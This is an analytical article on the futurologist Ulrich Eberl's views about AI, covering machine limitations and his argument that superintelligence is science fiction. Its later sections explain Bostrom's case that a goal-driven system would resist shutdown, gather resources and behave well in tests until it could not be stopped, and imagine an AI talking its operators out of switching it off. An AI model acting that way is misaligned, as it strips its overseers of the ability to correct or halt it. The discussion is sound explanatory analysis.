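# Ulrich Eberl on AI risk, superintelligence and machine autonomy

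## Who Ulrich Eberl is and why he expects more good than harm

Ulrich Eberl, born in Regensburg in 1962, is a German physicist, science journalist and futurologist who writes and lectures about robots and artificial intelligence (AI). He expects intelligent machines to do far more good than harm if people handle them well. He regards a machine that outperforms humans in every field as science fiction. He argued this most fully in *Was ist Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), an essay for a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education.

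### Career and books

Eberl earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in 1992 with a thesis on the first trillionth of a second of photosynthesis. His field was biophysics, according to DAI Heidelberg's *Ulrich Eberl*, an announcement for one of his lectures. He then worked for the carmaker Daimler and spent about two decades at Siemens, where he ran worldwide communication on research and future trends until 2015 and founded the magazine *Pictures of the Future*. He set up his own editorial office, SciPress, in 2016, according to TUM's alumni profile *My Robot Is Almost like One of the Family* (2018). He often lectures alongside Nao Bluestar, a 60-centimetre humanoid robot that he calls a gimmick for now and has taught to dance and recite Hamlet.

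According to TUM, Eberl's two former employers, one of them Siemens, worked on mobility, energy supply, health, demographic change, urban development and, increasingly, digitalisation and the production of the future. Eberl says society cannot do without smart machines in nearly the same fields, and Siemens sells equipment for most of them. His job at Siemens was to tell the public why such research mattered. The job gave him years of contact with engineers who knew what a power grid or a factory requires. His background does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources on how badly society needs these products.

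His books include both technology forecasting and fiction. *Zukunft 2050* (2011) describes how researchers are already inventing the future. *Tatort Zukunft* (2014) is a crime novel set in 2050, in which all the evidence for a murder points to a robot, although robots supposedly cannot kill. *Smarte Maschinen* followed in 2016. In *33 Fragen, 33 Antworten* (2020), he answers the questions about AI that audiences ask him most often. The *Physik Journal* printed short notices of this book and the novel next to reviews by Eberl and the AI researcher Marco Huber (Eberl and Huber, 2020). *Unsere Überlebensformel* (2022) covers a wider subject, nine global crises and what science can do about them. The *Physik Journal*'s reviewer noted that Eberl presents human beings in it as both the cause of these crises and the ones who solve them. He seems to see the human role in the same way when he writes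 about machines.

### What he means by smart machines

"Smart machines" (*smarte Maschinen*) is Eberl's term for software, robots, vehicles and infrastructure that learn from data instead of only following fixed rules. In *Smarte Maschinen* (2016), the researchers he interviewed describe step-by-step programming as a thing of the past. They want machines that perceive changes around them, draw conclusions, plan and act without a human specifying every detail beforehand. Eberl includes self-driving cars, which he regards as robots on wheels, and programs that use sensor readings to predict which wind turbine will soon fail.

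These examples differ in machine autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a human directing each step. The turbine program issues a warning and an engineer decides what to do, whereas the car has to brake by itself. The robots that open the 2016 book fall between these two. In June 2015, 23 teams brought machines to Pomona, California, for the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. The robots had to drive a car, open a door, turn a valve and drill a hole in a wall, while human operators out of sight helped steer them over a radio link that kept failing. The winner, Hubo from South Korea, finished in a record 44 minutes. Other robots got stuck in front of the door for minutes at a time.

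Learning matters because people cannot write down rules for most of the things they do easily. Eberl's example is recognising a tree. A programmer could describe a trunk and branches, but an electricity pylon has something like both, and leaves do not help because trees can be bare in winter. Researchers spent decades on expert systems, programs built from if-then rules, and many gave up in frustration in the 1970s when such systems failed at speech and images.

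A neural network avoids this difficulty. It is a program of connected artificial neurons that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Given enough photographs of trees, it learns to recognise trees in new pictures without anyone specifying which features to look for. Eberl explains this learning by analogy with the brain, saying that connections grow stronger with frequent use, as the link between a red light and danger does in a driver. This simplification leaves out how engineers usually train these networks. The training program compares the network's answer with the correct one, calculates whether making each connection slightly stronger or weaker would have reduced the error, and adjusts it accordingly, so a frequently used connection may grow weaker. What the network learns depends on the examples and on the measure of error its developers chose, which is one reason its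 behaviour can surprise them.

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. In an image network, early layers typically respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. Eberl says that networks in the 1980s had a few thousand neurons in a few layers, while systems of his own day had billions of neurons in up to 30 layers.

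Large language models became widely known only after he had written this. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. During training it estimates which word or piece of a word comes next, and the training program adjusts the network's connections according to how far off the estimate was. Developers then train it further on good answers and on people's ratings of its output, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was built this way. Eberl based what he wrote in 2018 about the abilities of machines on older systems. His examples of machine language were the assistants Siri and Alexa, the translation programs Google Translate and DeepL, and IBM's Watson, which had beaten two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

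### Three causes of the boom

Eberl attributes the sudden progress of the 2010s to hardware, learning algorithms and data. He points out that the strongest supercomputers of the mid-1990s performed about 100 billion operations a second, which a good smartphone could do by 2018 at a ten-thousandth of the cost. He expects chips to improve another thousandfold by 2040, so that the computing power of a 500-euro notebook would then cost 50 cents. That would take about ten doublings in 22 years, or one roughly every 2.2 years. He concedes that chip structures will soon reach a physical limit on how small they can get, but he counts on stacked components and more energy-efficient designs to keep up the pace.

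Eberl's main example of the power of learning algorithms is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's subsidiary DeepMind built in 2017. It started with only the rules of the board game Go and improved by playing against itself. After three days it had overtaken the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 the year before, and after three weeks it played better than any human ever had. The engineer Arthur Samuel had used the same idea in the 1950s, when he had a draughts program play itself until he could no longer beat it. AlphaGo Zero differed mainly in the scale on which it could practise.

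The data came from the internet. Eberl estimates that people and machines produce ten times more new data every day than all the world's books contain, and he says that every search, voice command and translation request gives machines more to learn from. Cheap cameras and sensors add more.

All three causes of the boom, including faster chips and better algorithms, can help a hospital or an arms manufacturer, so the boom by itself is no reason for optimism or alarm. Eberl is optimistic because of what he thinks societies will have to use the machines for.

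### The argument from need

In 2016 Eberl gave figures for these pressures. The number of people over 65 would triple to 1.5 billion by 2050, and by 2060 a third of Germans would be over 65 and one in eight over 80. Slowing climate change would mean replacing thousands of medium-sized and large power stations with many millions of small generating units that need coordinating. Asian cities were growing by about 100,000 people a day. At that stage he was still asking, in part, whether robots, autonomous vehicles and smart homes could help old people live more independently, and whether data analysis and robotics could keep German industry competitive.

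Two years later Eberl had dropped the question. He wrote that there was "no doubt" that people would need smart machines: autonomous vehicles and smart homes for an ageing population, smart grids for renewable energy, smart factories for a flexible industry and smart cities for a decent urban life. TUM quotes him as concluding the same year that "we should not fight it, but rather make it as safe as possible". He held to the argument after ChatGPT appeared. In the July 2023 interview *Work on the solutions is finally underway* (2023), the magazine of the inspection company TÜV NORD asked him whether AI could help with the world's crises or was more of a danger, as some people warned. He replied that smart machines are a great help if "used responsibly", and said nothing else about the danger. His examples were satellites that detect illegal slash-and-burn farming, drones that show farmers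 in India and Ghana where to irrigate or fertilise, and software that finds faults in trains before they break down. He added that energy systems with millions of solar and wind plants, electric cars and storage units would not be feasible without AI.

The four needs are not equally strong. The grid is the strongest case, because wind and sunshine vary from hour to hour and no control room could direct millions of small producers by hand. But ordinary control software does some of this work, so the need for computers is not entirely a need for machines that learn. Care for the elderly needs robots only in a looser sense. Robots might make care easier, but so would more nurses, and a society could reasonably choose to pay for nurses instead. Industrial competitiveness is a different kind of need. A German factory has to automate largely because its rivals do, and that pressure can push firms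 to adopt machines faster than they can make them safe.

### "If we do it right"

Eberl ends the 2018 essay by saying that "if we do it right" ("Wenn wir es richtig machen"), smart machines will benefit people far more than they harm them. He does not think that good results come about by themselves. One of his examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in spring 2016 to learn conversation from internet users. Within 24 hours it was denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. Eberl concludes that the quality of the teachers decides the result, and that building reliable, ethically sound learning machines will be an important task for the future. He also wants a worldwide ban on combat robots.

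If the condition of "doing it right" means using machines so that they cause little harm, the claim is true by definition. To make it a forecast, Eberl would have to say what people must do and give some reason to think that they can and will do it. His ban on combat robots is specific enough to test. But "reliable" and "ethically sound" are goals, and the hard part is reaching them with a system that learns its behaviour from examples.

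Who "we" are also matters. Most benefits grow with the number of people who use AI well. If nine out of ten grid operators do, nine regions have a better power supply. But one careless developer or one attacker may be enough to cause some harms. To prevent those, nearly everyone would have to do it right, which is far more than Eberl's phrase suggests.

### What the need for machines can prove

Nearly all the benefits Eberl lists come from specialist systems, which are good at one kind of task and cannot carry their skill over to others. A program that inspects images of crops may overlook a pest and lose the farmer part of a harvest, but it cannot do anything else. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools on its own to pursue a task over many steps, can go wrong in ways its users did not foresee, because it chooses the steps. A good record with crop images is very little evidence of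 how such an agent will behave. Yet Eberl's term "smart machines" covers both, and his 2016 definition expressly includes machines that plan and act for themselves. Using one term for both makes it easy to carry confidence over from the first kind to the second without noticing.

Eberl could answer that he never inferred safety from usefulness. He says that people need the machines and should *therefore* make them safe, which is reasonable. But then the argument from need works only against people who would give up AI altogether. It does not establish how large the remaining danger is, or whether to build the more autonomous systems at all. A country could run its grid with specialist software and decline to build general-purpose agents. His best reply is that the two are hard to separate, because the same chips, algorithms and data improve both. That is plausible, but it means that developing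 the specialist systems also brings the risks of the general ones, so it does not show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

Eberl's own book describes the disaster that prompted the DARPA contest. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima nuclear plant's power supply, and a tsunami then disabled the emergency generators. Workers tried to open valves to let out explosive hydrogen, but the radiation drove them back, and the authorities had to evacuate about 150,000 people. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, thought robots might have reached the valves in time. Eberl tells the story to show what robots could do for people, and it does, but it shows just as well that Japan's need for electricity had no bearing on whether the generators could withstand a flood, which someone had to examine the generators to find out.

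### Would cars drive themselves by 2030?

One benefit Eberl promised in 2018 was that drivers would "soon" switch their cars to autopilot on motorways, and by about 2030 on country roads and in cities too. At the end of 2026 it is too early to tell whether the 2030 forecast is right, but developments since 2018 allow a provisional judgement.

The motorway part of Eberl's prediction came true late and in a restricted form. In December 2021, Germany approved a Mercedes-Benz system that drives on motorways with a driver ready to take back control. It was at first limited to 60 kilometres an hour, which in effect meant heavy traffic. In cities, the technology has gone further than a sceptic in 2018 would have guessed. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco and Los Angeles.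 It began taking ordinary passengers onto freeways only in late 2025, so it reached cities before motorways, the reverse of the order Eberl expected.

However, Eberl wrote of "our vehicles", the cars people own, on roads in general, not of a taxi fleet in areas that its operator has selected and mapped. His forecast is probably weakest for country roads, because they offer a fleet operator few passengers per kilometre. Many of the old people in his argument from need live in the country and have no bus to take when they can no longer drive. Driverless travel in cities thus supports his view of what machines would learn to do by 2030, but the benefit he had in mind for an ageing population depends on cars that can go anywhere their owners need to go.

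## What he says machines lack

Eberl expects cars to drive themselves through cities, but he thinks the machines behind them lack abilities a small child has. In the 2018 essay and in 2020, he wrote that deep-learning systems compare patterns without understanding them, need too many examples and have no common sense. He added that no machine had yet produced anything completely new, and that robots struggle with movements people find easy. His doubts about superintelligence rest partly on these weaknesses, so it matters which of them machines still have.

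### Comparing patterns

Eberl calls deep-learning systems masters of comparing patterns and nothing more. He says a network trained on pictures of animals will find animals in clouds and in the static on a screen, because it has no background knowledge. In 2020 he added that Japanese scientists had shown that changing one pixel could, in an extreme case, make a network label a horse as a frog with 99.9% certainty.

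This example is based on research by Su, Vargas and Sakurai, published in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They worked mainly with photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Their program began with 400 candidate changes, each giving the position and new colour of one pixel. It tried them on the network, combined them into new candidates and kept whichever raised the score of a wrong answer. On one collection of these images, it could make the network put 68% into at least one wrong category, with an average confidence of 73%. On larger photographs it succeeded with 16%, at an average confidence of 23%. The horse, which Eberl calls an "extreme case", was therefore far from typical.

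Engineers have since made networks harder to fool, mainly through adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered images in the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks hardened in this way with ordinary ones. The most robust network for the tiny photographs classified 93.6% correctly under normal conditions and 75.28% when an attacker could shift every pixel's colour values by up to about 3% of their range. The best ordinary network scored 99.5% on unaltered images, so the protection reduces accuracy. But an ordinary network may have no protection. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined one that scored almost 95% on unaltered images and zero under attack.

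Salvatore and his co-authors propose a geometric explanation. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. After many repetitions, they found that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one kind of thing. The network's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space that almost any picture of a dog lies very close to it. This would also explain the animals in the static. Even the most robust of the 18 networks they compared had regions far larger than those of real photographs.

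Hardened networks still do not see as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two such networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Whenever one network in a pair agreed with a person, the other had to disagree, so the average agreement could only be 50%. Each of the four networks scored close to that average, which shows that none was closer to human judgment than the others. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other hardened networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

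Models can also make mistakes on images that no attacker has altered. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 freely downloadable models that answer questions about images. Making the picture much darker lowered their scores by less than two percentage points on average, but a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by about eight, and the worst distortions by up to 34. Some commercial models have similar weaknesses. *BRUCE* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 as "capable but spatially fragile" on chemistry questions with distorted images.

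Such errors do not prove that a network understands nothing, just as optical illusions do not prove that people cannot see. There is also direct evidence that some networks learn more than surface patterns. At a German press briefing, Science Media Center's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), the linguist Michael Franke described a small language model that researchers had trained only on written sequences of chess moves. When they probed it, they found that it had also learned where the pieces stood and how they could legally move, so it had formed something like a picture of the board. Eberl is right that networks recognise images in an alien and fragile way, but "nothing more" goes too far.

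Franke himself did not think the model had a human concept of chess. He said a chess player can learn how a newly invented piece moves from two or three examples, whereas the model would need almost complete retraining. Eberl's second complaint is similar.

### Learning from a few examples

Eberl writes that a deep-learning system needs tens of thousands or even millions of examples to recognise a cat reliably, while a small child needs a few dozen and can then identify Puss in Boots and the Lion King as cats too.

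This comparison includes only the cats the child has seen, not the years the child has spent looking at everything else. The network starts with random connections and has to learn even what an edge or an eye looks like from the cat pictures. A fairer test is how quickly a network learns something new after broad training. A large language model can often do this from a few examples in the user's request, without any change to its connections.

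Franke linked his invented chess piece to a test of this ability called ARC-AGI. In its first two versions, the solver gets a few pairs of before-and-after pictures, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new picture. In August 2025 he pointed out that GPT-5 did much worse on the second version than Grok, a rival language model, and concluded that GPT-5 was no advance towards general intelligence. He expected machines to need deep conceptual changes to learn new rules as people do. Newer models have done far better on the test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 of November 2026 at 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third.

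The third version consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out how the game works, infer the goal and plan. The software around the AI model makes a large difference to the score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The model could learn a game from little experience, but this depended on a good memory.

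The evidence is less settled for pictures of ordinary things, which are closer to Eberl's cats. *Show Me Examples* (2026) introduces a task in which a model must infer a visual concept from a set of images, and the largest commercial models of mid-2026 failed it. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reviews a dispute over whether such models learn from example images at all. Several studies attribute the models' apparent success to the accompanying text, or to shortcuts such as copying the most common answer.

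Eberl's point about the total amount of training data has become stronger. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears no more than about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. Developers routinely train language models on trillions of words, and even one trillion is 25,000 times the upper estimate for a child.

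Frank also offers a possible reason for the gap. He modelled a child's ability to learn words as

θ = ξ + κ · log(t/a₀) + log H,

where t is the child's age, a₀ a reference age, H a constant for waking hours and ξ the child's basic efficiency. The important number is κ. If it equals 1, each hour of speech contributes as much as the one before, and if it is higher, later hours count for more. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. In data on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, κ came out between 10.6 and 13.3. For small language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, it stayed around 1. These were GPT-2 models, a design from 2019, and the children's figures come from parents' reports. Still, they suggest that children become better at learning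 as they learn, which ordinary training on text may not reproduce.

Machines no longer need thousands of examples for every new task, but they still need far more experience than a child to reach that point.

### Who advocated violence?

Eberl illustrates the role of common sense with the sentence "Die Beamten haben den Demonstranten verboten, sich zu versammeln, weil sie Gewalt befürworteten" ("The officials forbade the demonstrators to assemble because they advocated violence"). He says a person knows at once who "they" are, but a computer has great difficulty working it out.

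Grammar does not show which noun the pronoun refers to, because "die Beamten" and "die Demonstranten" are both plural and German uses "sie" for any plural noun. Word order does not settle it either. If the officials banned the assembly because "they" *feared* violence, the pronoun refers to the officials, although the sentence structure is the same. To choose correctly, a reader has to know that authorities ban gatherings to prevent violence, and that people who call for violence give them a reason to.

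The computer scientist Terry Winograd published the English original of this example in 1972. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed using pairs of such sentences as a test of machine intelligence, the Winograd Schema Challenge. At a competition in 2016, the best program solved 58%, not much better than guessing. Two years later, researchers at Google raised the score to about 64% with a simple method. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and checked which version a language model rated as more probable, "the demonstrators advocated violence" or "the officials advocated violence". Larger models with additional training on similar sentences passed 90% in 2019 (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2022), about a year after Eberl presented his example as a lasting difficulty.

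A model that solves Winograd's sentence may have memorised the answer, since both are all over the internet. It may also have learned that "demonstrators" and "violence" often occur together. The paired sentences are meant to rule out that shortcut, because both versions contain those two words but have different answers. Many of the pairs contain other clues, however. Kocijan and his co-authors, who include some of the test's original designers, do not conclude from machines' success on the test that they have acquired common sense.

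It does count against the conclusion Eberl drew from the example. He argued that common sense is not in Wikipedia or other encyclopedias, so machines can acquire it only by observing people over a long time. The first part is right, since no encyclopedia has an entry explaining that officials who ban rallies tend to be afraid of riots. But journalists and novelists take this for granted in thousands of texts, and a network that has to predict the next word does better if it picks up such unstated assumptions.

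Children probably acquire much of it the way Eberl describes. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained language models on transcripts of what individual children heard between six months and three years of age. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they made less progress on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificially generated text. A plausible interpretation is that children learn from what they see and handle while someone is talking, and that machines make up for lacking this experience by reading an enormous amount.

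Learning from text helps less with Eberl's other example, a self-driving car that brakes because the wind has blown a large paper bag onto the road. A language model can explain that paper bags are light and harmless, but the car has to recognise the bag from a few blurred frames before it brakes.

### Has a machine made anything new?

Eberl grants that programs can paint like Rembrandt and compose like Bach. He regards this as copying and recombining styles, and says that no machine has so far produced anything completely new.

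His own account of AlphaGo Zero, a few pages earlier, is hard to reconcile with this. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 largely by analysing 200 million positions a second. Go allows too many possible games for a computer to calculate them all, so AlphaGo Zero had to judge positions "intuitively", in Eberl's word. Its network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search program used these estimates to look ahead, and the network then learned to match the better judgments the search produced. After millions of games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In the 2017 paper that Eberl cites, its developers reported that it had rediscovered standard sequences of moves known to professionals and later came to prefer variations that were new to them. It had learned only from its own games,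 so it cannot have copied these variations from a human style.

Eberl could reply that people invented Go and told the program what counts as winning, so it found new moves but not a new kind of thing. Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof may require ideas that nobody has thought of. He mentions that programs were proving logical theorems sixty years earlier, as a sign of how good computers are at logic. Those programs mostly proved theorems already in textbooks.

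OpenAI's models had no existing proof to imitate when they proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a question about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

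They surely used methods that mathematicians had developed, and people had posed the problem, but the same is true of nearly every human proof. Hardly any scientist or composer has made something "completely new" if that means owing nothing to anyone. If it means a result that nobody had before, Eberl's claim was already doubtful when he made it and is now false. It might still be true that machines rarely decide for themselves which question deserves an answer, but Eberl's claim was broader.

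### Moving the chess pieces

Eberl also applies to robots the old saying that what is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. He says that opening doors and catching balls are among the simplest tasks for a healthy person but among the hardest for a robot. In 2020 he cited Sami Haddadin, a roboticist then at the Technical University of Munich, who said that moving the pieces in chess or Go is far harder for a machine than winning.

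Haddadin's team had spent years working out how best to teach a robot arm to open locks with any key. The arm first had to learn about its own body, including how many joints it had and how it moved when a force acted on it. It did so by matching basic physics equations with its own measurements. According to Eberl, it then learned the task faster, more cheaply and more precisely than with the usual neural-network methods. If an arm practises in simulation instead, a key that turns smoothly there may jam in a real lock, because simulated friction often differs from real friction.

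The chess example is out of date if taken literally. Since 2022, the Chinese company SenseTime has sold a tabletop robot arm that plays Chinese chess. But such an arm handles pieces of a known shape on a board of a known size, and it can fail badly when something else gets in the way. In July 2022, a chess robot at a Moscow tournament grabbed and broke the finger of a seven-year-old boy who had reached for the board too soon.

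Factories can arrange the work to suit the robot. By late 2025, humanoid robots from the Californian company Figure had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, repeating the same kind of movement. Homes are much less orderly. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots with two arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. They put dishes in the sink and straightened bedding but sometimes failed, for instance with unfamiliar drawer handles. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household humanoid priced at $20,000, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. An employee watching through Neo's cameras was to steer it remotely for chores it had not learned.

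Part of the difficulty is a lack of data. Developers can train a language model on trillions of written words, but nobody has kept a comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Eberl describes an early attempt to create one, in which 14 Google robots spent two months trying to grasp unfamiliar objects and pooled what they learned. He also hoped that robots would eventually download skills from one another. That would help, although a skill learned with one robot hand may not suit another.

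His claim about movement has held up best, but it fits poorly with his optimism. In the same essay he predicted that robots would clean, carry away the laundry and perhaps cook in private homes and homes for the elderly, all jobs that require the dexterity he said machines lack.

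## Why he places superintelligence in science fiction

In his 2018 essay, Eberl wrote that superintelligence, by which he means a machine that surpasses humans in every field, probably belongs in science fiction rather than among the real dangers. He was responding to the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who feared that such a machine might treat people as people treat annoying mosquitoes. Eberl holds this view even though he does not expect a shortage of computing power to hold machines back.

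### A brain's worth of hardware

Eberl expects chips to improve a thousandfold by 2040, which on one estimate would close the gap to the human brain. He cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who said that 1,000 dollars bought roughly the capacity of a mouse's brain, which has about 100 million nerve cells. A thousand times as many is 100 billion, slightly more than a human brain has. But this compares only quantities, and nobody would automatically know what program to run on such a computer.

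Eberl thinks machines could go further with neuromorphic chips, which reproduce nerve cells in electronic circuits instead of simulating them in software. These chips already worked 10,000 times faster than the brain, so they could run through a biological day in about ten seconds, while a supercomputer would have needed years. However, their networks had only about a million cells, a hundred-thousandth of the number in Kurzweil's comparison.

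The one limitation he names is energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, while a comparable supercomputer needs several megawatts, as much electricity as a town of 20,000 people. The best neuromorphic chips used at least 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as the brain. Eberl attributes much of the difference to conventional computers constantly moving data between memory and processor.

Energy use limits how many such machines people can afford, but it would not stop a government or a large company from building one, since the largest data centres of 2026 draw hundreds of megawatts. A machine also doesn't have to copy a brain to outperform one, as AlphaGo Zero showed at Go. Eberl himself concludes that hardware will place few restrictions on smart machines, so he needs a different argument for treating superintelligence as science fiction.

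### The argument from the body

Eberl's reasoning in 2018 has five steps:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, including mathematical, spatial, linguistic, logical, emotional and social ones.
2. A machine has no biological body. It does not eat, sleep, dream, grow or have children, and it does not know the storm of feelings that can seize a person. It can therefore never share all human experience.
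3. So no machine will have emotional and social intelligence comparable to a human's, even if it can read feelings and pretend to have them.
4. So no machine will surpass people in every field.
5. So superintelligence is not among the real dangers.

He hedges by calling the third step a prediction he "ventures" and by saying that superintelligence "wohl eher" (probably rather) belongs in science fiction. Part of his argument is that machines lack common sense and originality, but they have since caught up considerably in both. He regards their lack of a body as a much more fundamental problem, presumably because no amount of data or computing power would supply one.

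The first two steps are hard to dispute, since we can accept that a server never goes hungry without settling whether a machine could be conscious. The fourth follows from the third, because a machine isn't superior in every field if people stay ahead in even one. Two inferences remain doubtful. The first is that a machine that lacks certain experiences must also lack certain abilities, and the second is that a machine that isn't superior in every field isn't dangerous.

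### Does handling feelings require having them?

"Comparable" emotional intelligence could mean that a machine feels what people feel, or that it deals with feelings as well as people do. A machine's lack of a body is a reason to doubt that it could feel what people feel. But only its skill in dealing with feelings affects what it can achieve, and on that point Eberl's own examples weaken his case.

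Eberl reports that machines recognise anger, joy, sadness and surprise in faces better than many people do. In 2020 he added the example of software from audEERING, a company that grew out of the Technical University of Munich. The software analyses the pitch, timbre, volume and rhythm of a voice and can detect within seconds whether the speaker is frustrated, stressed or bored. He thought it would be valuable to call centres and advertisers, who presumably want to influence the people they listen to.

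Emotional intelligence also includes understanding why someone is upset and knowing what would help. Psychologists test this by describing a situation and asking for the best response. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six language models. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in earlier studies. Choosing a test answer is easier than calming a furious colleague, so the result does not prove that the models would do well in an office. It does show that a system can acquire much of the relevant knowledge without having experienced anger.

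The neurologist Antonio Damasio offers better support for Eberl. He studied patients with damage to the front of the brain who still scored normally on intelligence tests but had lost much of their emotional response. They made ruinous decisions about work and money. Damasio concluded that people need feelings to weigh their options. If he is right, a machine would need something that does the same job, though not necessarily a feeling. Eberl's essay describes a candidate. The small robot iCub, at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, learns through rewards, and he says an internal points account is enough to reward such a machine. The points make some actions preferable to others, whether or not iCub enjoys receiving them.

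Another of his examples is Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University that beat leading professionals in 2019. It bluffed successfully. Unlike a human player, it had no nerves to hide and needed only a good estimate of how often a bluff would work.

People may also supply the feelings a machine lacks. At the 2015 robot contest in California, Eberl noticed that spectators called the robots "he" instead of "it". When one named Chimp fell through a doorway, they let out a long, disappointed "Ooooh", and cheered when it got up by itself. The organiser, Gill Pratt, welcomed this sympathy because he thought people and robots would need it to work together, but it would be just as useful to a machine trying to manipulate someone.

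Eberl is probably right that some things will remain human. A widow may want to talk to someone who has also lost a husband, and a machine cannot be that person, however good its replies are. But this advantage would not protect anyone from a machine that was better at other things.

### Does danger require superiority in every field?

If a system without feelings were better than any human at science, long-term planning and persuasion, but worse at comforting the bereaved and bringing up children, it would not be a superintelligence by Eberl's definition. Even without a childhood, it could still find weaknesses in a bank's software, pay people who believe they are working for an ordinary company, and talk its operators out of switching it off.

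Some of these abilities already exist separately. AI models have proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. To test persuasion, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against another person or GPT-4. When the model received a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Winning a short debate with a stranger is much easier than persuading an engineer to leave a dangerous system running, but the experiment gives no sign that GPT-4's lack of a body held it back.

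Eberl accepts that a machine can be dangerous without being better than people at everything. He worries much more about autonomous weapons and lost jobs than about superintelligence, and a combat robot can kill without social skills. So the last step of his argument can only concern the danger that machines might take control from humanity. Even for that, it is unclear why machines would have to be better at everything, since people keep chimpanzees in zoos although chimpanzees are stronger and climb better.

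Eberl could make a better case by arguing that a machine without feelings has no ambition, envy or fear of death, and so has no obvious reason to turn against anyone.

### Bostrom's answer

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) Eberl cites, argued that a machine could become dangerous without any such feelings. He began by claiming that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not share human goals or reject its own as silly.

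Bostrom then pointed out that the same intermediate steps help achieve very different goals. Suppose a company tells a system to make as many paper clips as possible. The system will make none if someone switches it off, fewer if someone changes its goal, and more if it has extra money, computing power and raw materials. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire resources, even though it feels neither fear nor greed. While it is weak, it also has a reason to behave well until people can no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests would be limited evidence of safety.

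How suddenly this could happen depends on how fast the system improves. Bostrom expressed the rate as

dI/dt = O/R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R the difficulty of making further improvements. While people do the design work, O grows slowly. Once the system does most of it, O grows with I, and if R stays the same, each improvement speeds up the next. If R rises quickly because the easy improvements are used up, progress may stay slow even so. Bostrom thought a fast rise more likely than a slow one, but the equation cannot settle this without a way of measuring R.

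His argument assumes a system that pursues one goal consistently over a long time, which is a weaker point than the machine's lack of feelings. Developers train language models on human writing and people's ratings, which may produce a jumble of tendencies instead of a single goal. Such a system could still do harm, but it would be less likely to follow a long-term plan for taking power.

Eberl placed superintelligence in science fiction, but he still took Bostrom seriously. In a review for *Ein Standardwerk* (Eberl and Huber, 2020), he wrote that Bostrom had thought his experiment through consistently, and he called the book "eine wichtige Mahnung" (an important warning) to everyone working on AI. He summarised the danger as machines that surpass people in logical thinking, creativity and strategic planning. He did not list emotional intelligence, which two years earlier had been his main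 reason for dismissing superintelligence.

On the same page he reviewed *Leben 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, who draws the opposite conclusion from AI's lack of a body. Tegmark thinks AI could become far more capable than the brain precisely because it is not tied to biological material. Eberl reported this without objecting, but the review was only a few lines long and left little room for objections, so this does not mean he agreed.

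### Improbable dangers

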